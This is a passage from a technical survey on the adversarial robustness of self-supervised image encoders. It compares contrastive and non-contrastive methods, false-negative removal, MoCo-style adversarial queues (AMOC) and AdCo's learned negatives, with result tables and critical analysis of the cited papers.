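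Most of the benefit comes from using a target, even a random one. For SimSiam on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 32.28% when training with the untargeted attack to 42.85% with random targets and 44.71% with targets selected by both similarity and uncertainty. Selecting by similarity alone gave 44.59%, while selecting by uncertainty alone gave 40.35%, which is worse than random selection.

The following results from Kim, Ha and colleagues use linear evaluation on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255.

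| Method | Attack in training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | untargeted | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |
| BYOL | targeted | 84.52 | 31.20 | 22.01 |
| SimSiam | untargeted | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |
| SimSiam | targeted | 74.87 | 44.71 | 36.39 |
| RoCL | untargeted | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| RoCL | targeted | 80.06 | 45.37 | 27.95 |
| ACL | untargeted | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
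| ACL | targeted | 78.45 | 39.71 | 35.81 |

Training with targeted attacks improved both clean accuracy and robustness for BYOL and SimSiam, which supports the view that the untargeted attack was harmful. But the lack of negatives cannot be the whole explanation, because SimSiam also has none, and when trained with the untargeted attack it kept 24.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, while BYOL kept almost none. RoCL's result with squared distance also suggests that something else is involved.

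Targets hardly helped the two contrastive methods under AutoAttack, perhaps because their negatives already direct the attack towards other images. In the table, RoCL leads ACL by 3.5 points under PGD but trails it by almost nine under AutoAttack. With a target, SimSiam slightly exceeds both under AutoAttack but loses some clean accuracy.

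## Why contrastive encoders may be easier to attack

In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) tested supervised and contrastive networks that had no adversarial training. Both fell to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Their results differ at much smaller budgets, and Gupta and colleagues argue that contrastive networks fail sooner as the budget grows.

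One explanation is that false negatives cause training to spread individual images evenly over the feature space. This leaves little room between classes, so a small change to the pixels can move an image across a class boundary. If this is right, removing false negatives should make encoders harder to attack without adversarial training.

### Alignment and uniformity

The argument starts from two properties that Wang and Isola described in 2020. Alignment means two views of the same image have feature vectors that are close together. Uniformity means the feature vectors of different images, once scaled to length one, spread evenly over a sphere.

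Both properties follow from the InfoNCE loss. When the number of negatives $K$ is large, the positive hardly affects the sum in the denominator, and the loss is approximately

$$L \approx -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s^-_i/\tau)\right) + \log K$$

The first term falls as the two views of an image move together, the second falls as different images move apart, and the third is constant. Gupta and colleagues print a version with the logarithm inside the average over negatives, which would turn the second term into an average of similarities. Two tight clusters at opposite poles minimise that average just as well as an even spread does, so the logarithm must be outside the average for the term to favour uniformity.

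False negatives can make the contrastive loss lower when classes are spread out than when they are clustered. For example, two cats and two lorries can be placed on a circle, with perfectly aligned views and a temperature of 0.5. In an even arrangement, the cats sit at 0° and 90° and the lorries at 180° and 270°. Each query then has negatives with similarities of 0, 0 and −1, and its loss is 0.25. In a clustered arrangement, both cats sit at 0° and both lorries at 180°. Each query then has one false negative with a similarity of 1 and two true negatives with similarities of −1, and its loss is 0.71. If the false negatives are left out of the sum, the clustered arrangement has the lower loss, at 0.04 compared with 0.14 for the even one.

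In the even arrangement, the two cats are still next to each other, and a straight line separates them from the lorries. A contrastive encoder can therefore be accurate, because uniformity determines how far images spread but not which images are neighbours. But the cat at 0° is now as close to a lorry as to the other cat.

Gupta and colleagues treat the projector's output and the encoder's output as a single representation, which leaves a gap in the argument. The loss acts on the projector's output, but the final classifier normally uses the encoder's, and an even spread in one does not guarantee an even spread in the other.

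### From even spread to easy attacks

Gupta and colleagues connect uniformity with weak class separation by comparing areas on the sphere. If the whole surface has area $A$ and there are $C$ classes, each class has about $A/C$. In supervised training, the images of a class can contract towards a single point, so the distance within the class approaches zero and the ratio of between-class to within-class distance can grow without limit. In contrastive training, which uses no labels, each of the $N$ images takes up about $A/N$, so the ratio stays finite, at about $N/C$.

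This calculation is only a heuristic. It treats areas as distances, and it uses the space around one image as the typical distance within a class, even though a class that fills its share of the sphere has members on opposite sides of that share. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, $N/C$ is 5,000. Gupta and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.19 for the self-supervised encoder and 1.98 for the supervised one, which had the same kind of contrastive loss but used labels. The measurements confirm that labels improve separation, but the calculation does not predict the size of the improvement.

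The last step, from weak class separation to easy attacks, leaves out how far a change in the pixels moves the feature vector. Suppose an image's vector lies 0.6 from the nearest class boundary and each unit of pixel change moves it by at most 0.2. An attack then needs at least three units. Halving the distance to the boundary lowers that minimum to 1.5 units, but if each unit also moves the vector only half as far, the minimum is three again. Gupta and colleagues assume that deep classifiers are smooth enough for distance in feature space to reflect distance in pixels. But one encoder may still be smoother than another, so class separation alone is not enough to determine which is easier to attack.

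### The controlled experiments

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) for 1,000 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. They compared supervised training using cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, with supervised and self-supervised contrastive training. Supervised contrastive training treats all images of a class as positives for one another. All three methods used the same image alterations, except that cross-entropy training used weaker colour distortion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

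| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, $\ell_2$, 0.25 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-supervised contrastive | 92.7 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 74.9 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised contrastive | 76.3 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
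| CIFAR-100 | Self-supervised contrastive | 68.9 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised encoder did worst under every attack. The most informative comparison is between the two contrastive encoders, which differ mainly in their use of labels. On CIFAR-10, using labels raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 13.7% to 24.3%. Labels remove false negatives by stopping images of the same class from repelling one another, but they also make those images attract, so the gain may not come from removing false negatives alone. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training did worse than cross-entropy under five of six attacks, so pulling each class into a tight cluster does not always help.

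The exact figures depend on how the attack is set up. Elsewhere in their paper, Gupta and colleagues report 17.1% accuracy for a self-supervised CIFAR-10 network under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. This is about twice the figure in the table, although the budget and clean accuracy are the same.

Networks with different clean accuracies can be compared by their relative drop, the fraction of clean accuracy lost under attack. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, it was 81% for cross-entropy and 85% for the self-supervised encoder. If an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the relative drop is the share of initially correct images that the attack makes the network misclassify. The measure tends to favour less accurate networks, because a more accurate one also gets harder images right, and these probably lie closer to class boundaries and fail first. It also hides differences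 under strong attacks, where every network's drop approaches 100%. Neither problem can explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the self-supervised encoder had lower clean accuracy and still had the larger relative drop.

One comparison in the video experiments avoids the problem of unequal clean accuracy. On UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, a supervised network and the contrastive method CVRL scored almost the same on clean clips (59.4% and 60.2%). Under FGSM with a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 26.6% for the supervised network and 6.0% for CVRL. On HMDB51, another clip collection, the contrastive method TCLR had nearly twice the supervised network's clean accuracy (47.6% against 24.8%) but less than half its accuracy under the same attack (5.7% against 12.2%). Gupta and colleagues report a relative drop of 77% for TCLR, apparently because they used the supervised network's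 clean accuracy as the baseline. Using TCLR's own clean accuracy gives 88%.

### Encoders without negatives

If false negatives cause the weakness, methods that use no negatives should not have it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with pretrained ResNet-50 encoders. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.25/255, the supervised network kept 16.16% accuracy, SimCLR kept 4.41%, and BYOL, which uses no negatives, kept 17.34%. BYOL also had a smaller relative drop in accuracy than the supervised network in all six tests.

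SwAV fits the explanation less well. It has no contrastive loss and instead learns by assigning the views of an image to the same cluster while keeping the clusters equal in size. Its relative drop was larger than the supervised network's in every test, and larger than SimCLR's in every test except AutoAttack. Gupta and colleagues reply that equal clusters also force the images to spread evenly in feature space. If so, uniformity causes the weakness, and false negatives are only one way to produce uniformity. Measuring uniformity in SwAV and BYOL would test this reply, but they did not do so.

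They also compared vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Under the same AutoAttack budget, the supervised transformer kept 46.99% accuracy and MoCo v3, a contrastive method, kept 27.88%. DINO, which uses no negatives, kept the most, 51.46%. But under PGD with the larger budget of 1/255, the supervised transformer kept 27.53% and DINO only 14.14%.

The rate of false negatives does not track the size of the gap either. False negatives are about a hundred times rarer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, yet SimCLR still lost far more of its accuracy there than the supervised network did. The rate may understate their effect, since false negatives tend to lie close to the query and the loss gives close negatives the most weight. The experiments on the two datasets also used different networks and budgets.

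Ordinary image damage produced a similar ranking. Gupta and colleagues tested 15 kinds, such as blur, noise and fog, and focused on the mildest level. On average, the drop in accuracy was 33% larger for SimCLR than for the supervised network and 12% larger for SwAV, while BYOL did about as well as the supervised network. SimCLR was robust to changes in brightness and contrast, which resemble the changes made to images during its training.

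### Removing false negatives

A more direct test is to remove likely false negatives and see whether the encoder becomes more robust. Gupta and colleagues do this with adaptive false-negative cancellation. During training, they measure the similarity between the query and each other image in the batch, and exclude images above a similarity threshold from the negatives. The threshold starts high, because an untrained encoder's similarities are not very informative, and falls as the features improve, from 0.99 to 0.7 in the best version. They do not treat the removed images as positives, because wrong guesses early in training would then pull different classes together.

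The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 with two earlier ones, FNC and IFND, which were designed to improve clean accuracy. FNC uses a fixed threshold and removes a set number of the most similar images, while IFND guesses labels by clustering. None of the encoders was adversarially trained. Figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
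|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9 | 28.6 | 16.3 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1 | 30.1 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| Threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5 | 33.6 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 24.3 | 11.5 |

Gupta and colleagues say that their method closes up to 68% of the gap to supervised contrastive training, measured by relative drops in accuracy. In plain accuracy, it closes between 53% and 63% of the gap, depending on the attack. The improved self-supervised encoder also scores higher than one trained with ordinary cross-entropy under both FGSM budgets and under AutoAttack at 1/255 (19.3% against 18.6%).

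This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, but another is possible. A similarity threshold also removes negatives from other classes that lie close to the query, so the gain may come from weaker repulsion between neighbours of any class. FNC and IFND also remove suspected false negatives and gave the highest clean accuracy of the self-supervised encoders, but they added little robustness. An experiment that used the true labels to remove only the false negatives, without pulling images of the same class together, would separate the two explanations.

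With adversarial training, removing false negatives matters much less. Adding the method to RoCL raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 40.8% to 43.1%, and adding it to ACL raised accuracy from 39.8% to 41.3%. Clean accuracy rose by almost two points in both cases. The gains under attack are small compared with the roughly 40 points that adversarial training provides at this budget. The RoCL baseline is also almost 14 points higher than the one Kim, Ha and colleagues measured under the same attack and budget, so differences in set-up can affect robust accuracy more than removing false negatives does.

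### A comparison with the opposite conclusion

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gursoy, compares seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet and concludes that the self-supervised ones are generally more robust. They present this as a contradiction of Gupta and colleagues.

Most of the contradiction disappears when the comparison uses the same encoders and the same attack. The FGSM and PGD columns in the table give accuracy in per cent under attacks with a budget of 0.25/255. Both groups ran PGD for 40 steps. The last two columns give relative drops from the later study, averaged over 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image.

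| ResNet-50 encoder | FGSM, Gupta | FGSM, Çağatan | PGD, Gupta | PGD, Çağatan | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.20 | 38.83 | 28.22 | 35.39 | 59% | 50% |
| SimCLR | 24.33 | 24.29 | 10.89 | 26.79 | 61% | 44% |
| SwAV | 23.35 | 24.71 | 11.73 | 26.73 | 63% | 50% |
| BYOL | 39.40 | 39.41 | 32.61 | 39.82 | 56% | 39% |
| MoCo v3 | not tested | 42.67 | not tested | 42.56 | 54% | 36% |

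The FGSM results are nearly identical, and both groups find SimCLR and SwAV weaker than the supervised network against per-image attacks. SimCLR does better than the supervised network only when the average includes universal perturbations, and only in relative terms. Its accuracy then drops by 53% overall, compared with 55% for the supervised network, but its average accuracy under attack is still lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.5%. The ranking here therefore depends on the measure used, which was not the case on CIFAR.

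The averages also depend on which attacks they include. Changing a single pixel reduced the supervised network's accuracy only from 76.13% to 73.27%, while another attack reduced every network's accuracy to zero. AutoAttack was not among the 18 per-image attacks. The PGD results in the later study are suspicious, because 40 steps of PGD left SimCLR with higher accuracy than one step of FGSM at the same budget. A well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, so a poorly chosen step size or other setting probably weakened it. In Gupta and colleagues' version, PGD was much stronger and the gap between SimCLR and the supervised network was about twice as wide.

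The ResNet-50 results for MoCo v3 and DINO conflict with the idea that false negatives make encoders easier to attack. MoCo v3 uses the InfoNCE loss and therefore has false negatives, but as a ResNet-50 it beat the supervised network under FGSM and on both averages. Gupta and colleagues tested it only as a vision transformer, where it did much worse than the supervised transformer. Çağatan and colleagues got the same FGSM accuracy for that transformer, 46.69%, so the disagreement about MoCo v3 comes from the choice of network. DINO has no negatives, but as a ResNet-50 it had the largest per-image drop of all eight encoders, 64%.

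Other parts of the training recipe may matter more than negatives. MoCo v1, v2 and v3 all use the InfoNCE loss, but their overall drops were 71%, 52% and 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvements to the projector added in v2 and the prediction network added in v3. They also suggest that a momentum encoder helps, but all three versions have one, including the least robust. The published encoders differ in several ways at once, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

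The image alterations used in training provide clearer evidence, because Çağatan and colleagues tested BYOL both with and without colour distortion. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, accuracy fell by 47% for the standard version, from 74.57% to 39.41%, and by 63% for the version without colour distortion, from 63.77% to 23.45%. The second drop is almost as large as SimCLR's 65%, although BYOL has no false negatives. The gap between the two versions is much smaller when averaged over all per-image attacks, with drops of 56% and 60%. Longer training changed these averages little, with SwAV's drop at 66% after 100 epochs and 63% after 800.

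### Resistant features, poorly separated classes

Research on supervised networks gives a reason to expect contrastive encoders to be more robust. According to one influential theory, ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. A supervised classifier uses these non-robust patterns because they improve its accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines this theory across different kinds of training. Çağatan and colleagues cite it as evidence that these patterns are less useful in contrastive learning and other self-supervised methods.

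Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, found that contrastive features resisted perturbation better than supervised ones. But the classes were less well separated, which limited how much these features improved the whole classifier's robustness. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' results, because robustness depends on both how far an attack moves the feature vector and how far that vector is from a class boundary. A contrastive encoder's features can move less but start closer to a boundary, and the balance may differ between encoders.

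Çağatan and colleagues tested the role of separation more directly by measuring distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 for their eight encoders. They found no meaningful correlation with robustness, which is evidence against ranking methods by class separation alone. However, eight encoders is a small sample, and some of the attack results were irregular, which could hide a real relationship. For example, SimCLR scored 37.86% under FGSM at 0.25/255 but 59.88% at the larger budget of 1/255.

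They also compared how far an FGSM attack moved the encoder's features and the linear classifier's class scores. On ImageNet, the scores moved 3.0 times as far as the features in the supervised network, 7.7 times in SimCLR, 12.5 times in BYOL and 17.4 times in SwAV. Some of the weakness may therefore arise in the linear layer, which turns a modest change in the features into a large change in the scores. However, the ratio depends on the scale of the features, and it does not rank the encoders by robustness, since BYOL has a higher ratio than SimCLR but is harder to attack.

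## Adversarial training with a queue of stored negatives

RoCL and ACL take their negatives from the current batch, while MoCo's queue provides thousands even when the batch is small. This would suit adversarial training because every image in the batch needs several attack steps. But the stored vectors come from older versions of the network, and the features of attacked images may go out of date especially quickly.

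### What the attack can change

When an attack changes the pixels of one view, only the query moves, because the momentum encoder computes the positive from the other view and the negatives come from the queue. As Qi and Shah note, the queue stores features without their images, so an attack cannot move the negatives by changing pixels. Such an attack can move the negatives in a batch-based method. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, point out that CLAE's attack changes all the images in a batch together to raise their joint loss.

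Let $q$ be the query vector, $k^+$ the positive and $k^-_i$ the stored negatives, all scaled to length one, and let $p^+$ and $p_i$ be their shares in the InfoNCE softmax. The gradient of the loss with respect to the query is

$$\nabla_q L = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,k^-_i - (1-p^+)\,k^+\right)$$

The attack raises the loss by moving the query away from the positive and towards a weighted sum of the negatives. Backpropagation through the query encoder turns this direction into changes to the pixels. The positive and the negatives stay fixed across PGD steps, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the query encoder.

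With a long queue, an attack raises the loss more by moving the query towards a whole group of similar negatives than towards any single one. Suppose the query has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive and 0 to each of 32,768 negatives, with a temperature of 0.2. The loss is then 6.40. Lowering the similarity to the positive to 0.4 adds 2.0 to the loss, while raising the similarity to one negative to 0.6 adds less than 0.001. Raising the similarity to 0.6 for a tenth of the queue, which is about the share of one CIFAR-10 class, adds 1.07.

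### Why stored features go out of date

The age of the stored vectors depends on queue length and batch size. A queue of 32,768 vectors filled in batches of 64 holds the last 512 batches, about two thirds of an epoch on CIFAR-10. With a momentum of 0.999, the momentum encoder's weights from 512 steps ago make up 60% of its current weights. For the 16-batch queue that He and colleagues tested, the figure is 98%.

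Features of attacked images also go out of date because PGD chooses each perturbation for the exact weights of one training step, and the next update trains the encoder to resist it. A few hundred steps later, the same altered pixels may no longer mislead the encoder, but the queue still holds the vector from when they did. The negatives then represent weaknesses the encoder no longer has. This is a prediction from how the attack works, and the experiments below test it only indirectly. *AdCo* (2021), described in the next section, avoids old vectors by learning its negatives.

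### How AMOC works

*Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu and Yang, 2020) introduced AMOC, which keeps one queue for features of clean images and another for features of attacked images. Li is a coauthor of the revised version, in which some results differ.

Both the query encoder and the momentum encoder have separate batch-normalisation parameters for clean and attacked images, as in ACL. In the version of AMOC that refills both queues, a training step runs as follows:

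1. AMOC makes two views, $v$ and $v'$, of each image. The momentum encoder computes the feature vector of $v'$ with its clean normalisation, and this vector becomes the positive.
2. PGD takes five steps to find a change δ to the pixels of $v$ that raises the contrastive loss.
3. The query encoder processes $v$ with its clean normalisation and $v+\delta$ with its adversarial normalisation. This gives a clean query and an attacked query.
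4. AMOC computes a loss for each query, updates the query encoder by backpropagation, and moves the momentum encoder's weights a little towards the new ones.
5. The momentum encoder processes the attacked views too. The clean features enter the clean queue, the attacked features enter the adversarial queue, and the oldest batch leaves each queue.

With $M_{clean}$ and $M_{adv}$ for the two queues, the loss is

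$$L_{AMOC} = \lambda\,L(v;\{v'\};M_{clean}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(v+\delta;\{v'\};M_{adv})$$

The first term is the ordinary MoCo loss. The second trains the encoder to pull the attacked view towards the clean view of the same image and away from the stored attacked features. Xu and Yang write the training problem as a minimisation over the weights of both encoders, but the gradient updates only the query encoder.

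The new features must enter the queues after the loss has used the old ones. If the positive entered the clean queue first, it would also count as a negative. Its share of the softmax could never exceed one half, and the loss would push the query away from the vector it should match.

Xu and Yang used a ResNet-18, queues of 32,768 vectors, a momentum of 0.999, a temperature of 0.2 and equal weights for the two losses (λ = 0.5). Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked well. In the revised version, giving the clean loss too much weight harmed robustness more than giving it too little.

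### AMOC and ACL on CIFAR-10

The revised paper compares the methods after 200 epochs of pretraining. AMOC used batches of 64 images and reached 77.74% accuracy on clean images and 37.56% under attack. ACL used batches of 512 but reached only 77.17% and 33.19%.

The queue may not account for all of this gain. Over the same number of epochs, a batch of 64 gives eight times as many weight updates as a batch of 512 (about 156,000 compared with 20,000), and the extra updates alone could speed up learning. Separating the two effects would require running ACL with a batch of 64 or AMOC with a batch of 512.

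The first version of the paper also reports longer training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For AMOC, the attack is twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The AMOC figures come from a simpler variant that uses the clean queue for both queries. The results of a variant with an adversarial queue differed by at most 1.2 points.

| Test and length of pretraining | ACL, clean | ACL, PGD | AMOC, clean | AMOC, PGD |
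|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear evaluation, 1,000 epochs | 79.76 | 30.31 | 86.15 | 44.89 |
| Robust linear evaluation, 1,000 epochs | 74.22 | 44.22 | 84.22 | 50.83 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, 200 epochs | 81.21 | 48.83 | 83.04 | 52.09 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, 1,000 epochs | 82.19 | 52.82 | 83.39 | 53.35 |

With a frozen encoder and 1,000 epochs of pretraining, AMOC leads under attack by almost 15 points when the linear layer trains on clean images, and by almost seven when it trains on attacked ones. Fine-tuning the whole network instead reduces the lead to half a point. With 200 epochs of pretraining, AMOC is still 3.3 points ahead under attack after fine-tuning.

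That half-point difference is also unreliable because the two methods were fine-tuned with different losses. Xu and Yang fine-tuned AMOC with ordinary cross-entropy on attacked images, but took ACL's fine-tuned result at 1,000 epochs from Jiang and colleagues, who used the TRADES loss. It is safer to conclude that AMOC reaches a given level of robustness in fewer epochs, because its fine-tuned accuracy under attack after 200 epochs was close to ACL's after 1,000.

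The frozen encoder looks less robust under AutoAttack. The next table, again in per cent, compares AMOC after 1,000 epochs of pretraining with two supervised defences on the same type of network.

| Method | Clean | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.91 | 45.12 | 41.33 | 52.44 |
| TRADES | 80.68 | 51.64 | 47.30 | 58.11 |
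| AMOC, robust linear evaluation | 84.22 | 50.89 | 40.89 | 67.36 |
| AMOC, adversarial fine-tuning | 83.39 | 53.35 | 48.06 | 59.49 |

Under PGD, the frozen AMOC encoder is almost six points more accurate than the network from supervised adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it is slightly less accurate. PGD overstates the frozen encoder's robustness by ten points, about twice as much as for the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning makes AMOC the most robust of the four under AutoAttack, though by less than a point over TRADES. It also lowers accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack by almost eight points, so the best choice depends on which changes an attacker can make.

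### Does the adversarial queue help?

AMOC requires choosing whether to attack the query, the positive or both, and which queue supplies the negatives for the second loss. Xu and Yang tried the possible combinations, always adding the ordinary MoCo loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent after 200 epochs, with a linear layer trained on clean images.

| Query | Positive | Queue in the second loss | Clean | PGD |
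|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | 82.01 | 0.14 |
| clean | attacked | clean | 78.46 | 0.00 |
| clean | attacked | adversarial | 79.29 | 0.00 |
| attacked | clean | clean | 78.74 | 36.87 |
| attacked | clean | adversarial, never refilled | 77.52 | 37.01 |
| attacked | clean | adversarial, refilled | 79.10 | 37.12 |
| attacked | attacked | clean | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| attacked | attacked | adversarial | 68.52 | 34.44 |

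The first row is plain MoCo, which has almost no robustness. Attacking only the positive does not help either. Xu and Yang suggest that perturbing the momentum encoder's input makes training unstable, but these two encoders still classified more than 78% of clean images correctly. A simpler explanation is that no gradient passes through the momentum encoder, so when only the positive comes from an attacked image, the query encoder is never trained on one.

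Attacking the query during training provides nearly all the robustness, and the choice of queue then makes almost no difference. The model trained with a refilled adversarial queue scored a quarter of a point higher under attack than the one trained with a clean queue, and 0.4 points higher on clean images. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs.

In the row where the adversarial queue is never refilled, the momentum encoder processes only clean views, so it produces no attacked features to store. Xu and Yang noticed that the vectors in this queue stayed the same throughout training, so they added the refilled version, which passes the attacked views through the momentum encoder after each step. They did not explain why the method still worked without refilling.

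The usual MoCo code initialises the queue with random vectors. If AMOC does the same, its constant queue contains no information about any image. Two random 128-dimensional vectors typically have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero, so there is no dense group of negatives that an attack could approach. The second loss would then mostly train the encoder to match the attacked view with its clean positive. This is consistent with RoCL's result for an attack that used squared distance and no negatives.

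If vectors that never change do as well as stored attacked features from recent batches, then fresher attacked features probably would not help much. The result does not show that AMOC could do without negatives, because the ordinary MoCo loss still uses a clean queue that is always up to date.

In the two rows where both views are attacked, accuracy depends heavily on the queue. With the clean queue it is 10%, the same as guessing. This is probably because the encoder can satisfy the second loss by giving every attacked image the same vector. The query then matches its positive under any attack and differs from the clean negatives. An adversarial queue prevents this because the negatives would have the same vector too. A clean positive also prevents it because the ordinary MoCo loss keeps the clean features of different images apart.

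### The finished encoder has no queue

An attacker of the finished encoder does not need to know what the queue contained, because engineers discard the queue, the momentum encoder and the projector after pretraining. The stored vectors would be of little direct use anyway, because they are outputs of the projector. In MoCo with a ResNet-50, they have far fewer dimensions than the encoder's output, so the two cannot be compared directly.

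Attackers who know the whole classifier can run PGD on it. Those who know only the encoder can change an image until its features match those of another image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska did this with a published MoCo v2 encoder and photographs of cats and dogs. After 50 attack steps, 76.43% of the altered images fooled a linear classifier that the attack had no access to.

Some papers use the word "attack" for a way of making training examples, which can be confused with an attack on an encoder in use. *MomentumContrast Self-Supervised Based Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Moshavash, Eftekhari and Bahraman, 2021) introduces a "MoCo-PGD attack" that makes images for pretraining. It feeds a perturbed view to the query encoder and another view to the momentum encoder, then changes the pixels of the first to raise MoCo's loss, which is computed using the queue. After pretraining on these images,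 the network goes through adversarial fine-tuning with labels. The reported robust accuracy is that of the fine-tuned classifier, which no longer uses the queue.

The table gives their results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Jigsaw and Rotation are older pretraining tasks, in which a network reassembles shuffled image patches or identifies how far an image has been rotated.

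| Pretraining | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 46.78 | 49.61 |
| Rotation | 47.56 | 50.40 |
| Selfie | 48.34 | 51.05 |
| RoCL | 49.66 | 52.44 |
| MoCo | 51.40 | 52.40 |
| MoCo v2 | 50.40 | 51.24 |

MoCo scores 1.7 points higher than RoCL on the smaller network and matches it on the larger one. The RoCL figures, and those for the older tasks on ResNet-50, come from other papers, so differences in fine-tuning may explain gaps of this size. The comparison also lacks a network pretrained with MoCo on clean images only, so we cannot tell whether the attacked images improved the pretraining or whether MoCo alone would have done as well.

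Moshavash and colleagues also report up to 91.18% accuracy for networks that they trained and tested with FGSM. This is suspiciously high because it exceeds even the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. The networks may have overfitted to FGSM, and the paper does not report their accuracy under PGD.

### Later work with queues

There seems to be little newer work on robust pretraining with a queue. In the closest experiment, Petrov and Kwiatkowska took a MoCo v2 encoder trained normally on ImageNet and briefly trained it further on attacked images. They compared three ways of making these images: moving an image's features away from those of the original, moving them towards those of another image, and raising MoCo's contrastive loss.

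Training against the attack that raises MoCo's loss gave the most robust features. One measure of robustness was how often an attacked image's features remained closer to its own original's than to any other image's. The rate was 0% for the original encoder, 17.0% after training against the attack towards another image, 35.6% for the attack away from the original, and 64.4% for the attack that raises MoCo's loss. But training against this last attack also reduced accuracy the most. The ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 67.4% to 57.2%, compared with about 60% for the other two attacks.

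The gain was also smaller when the attack took more steps. With three attack steps, the share of cat and dog images that fooled the classifier fell from 34.20% to 15.20% after training with MoCo's loss. With 50 steps, it fell only from 76.43% to 71.89%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska expect better results from attacking images throughout pretraining, which they did not try.

They repeated the experiment with MoCo v3, and the further training reduced accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.3 points, compared with 7.2 to 10.2 for MoCo v2. We can't infer the effect of the queue from this comparison, because the two models differ more than their names suggest. MoCo v3 takes its negatives from the current batch instead of a queue, and the version they tested was a vision transformer rather than a ResNet. The same caution applies to the MoCo v3 results in the previous section.

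Queues are still used for other purposes. *Additive Margin in Contrastive Self-Supervised Frameworks to Learn Discriminative Speaker Representations* (2024) uses one to learn features of speakers' voices. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) uses one to find parts of photographs that an image generator has filled in. Its queue stores each vector with a label, authentic or generated, and the negatives for each query are the 512 most similar vectors with the opposite label. AMOC's best variants, by contrast, use every vector in the chosen queue, including those that hardly affect the loss.

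## Adversaries that change features instead of images

MoCo takes its negatives from a queue of feature vectors produced by recent batches, and most of them lie too far from any given query to affect the loss much. *AdCo*, short for adversarial contrast, replaces the queue with 65,536 negatives that are trainable parameters, the same number of negatives as in MoCo's main experiments. Training updates the encoder's weights to lower the contrastive loss and the negatives to raise it. An updated negative no longer corresponds to any image, so this adversary works purely on features.

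### Negatives as free parameters

Let $q_1,\dots,q_B$ be the queries in a batch, $k^+_1,\dots,k^+_B$ their positives and $n_1,\dots,n_K$ the negatives, all of length one. AdCo's training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{n_1,\dots,n_K}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}-\log\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k^+_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k^+_i/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(q_i\cdot n_j/\tau)}$$

The negatives start as the features of randomly drawn training images. Training then alternates between a gradient descent step on the encoder's weights θ, which determine the queries, and a gradient ascent step on the negatives, which are then rescaled to length one.

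For a single query, $n_j$ appears only in the fraction's denominator. Differentiating the logarithm of that denominator gives

$$\nabla_{n_j}L=\frac{1}{\tau}\,p_j\,q$$

where $p_j$ is the negative's share of the softmax. For a whole batch, the gradient is the average of these terms, so an ascent step moves each negative towards a weighted sum of the queries. The share $p_j$ grows exponentially with similarity. A negative therefore moves mostly towards the queries it already resembles, and moving closer to them increases their weight in the next step.

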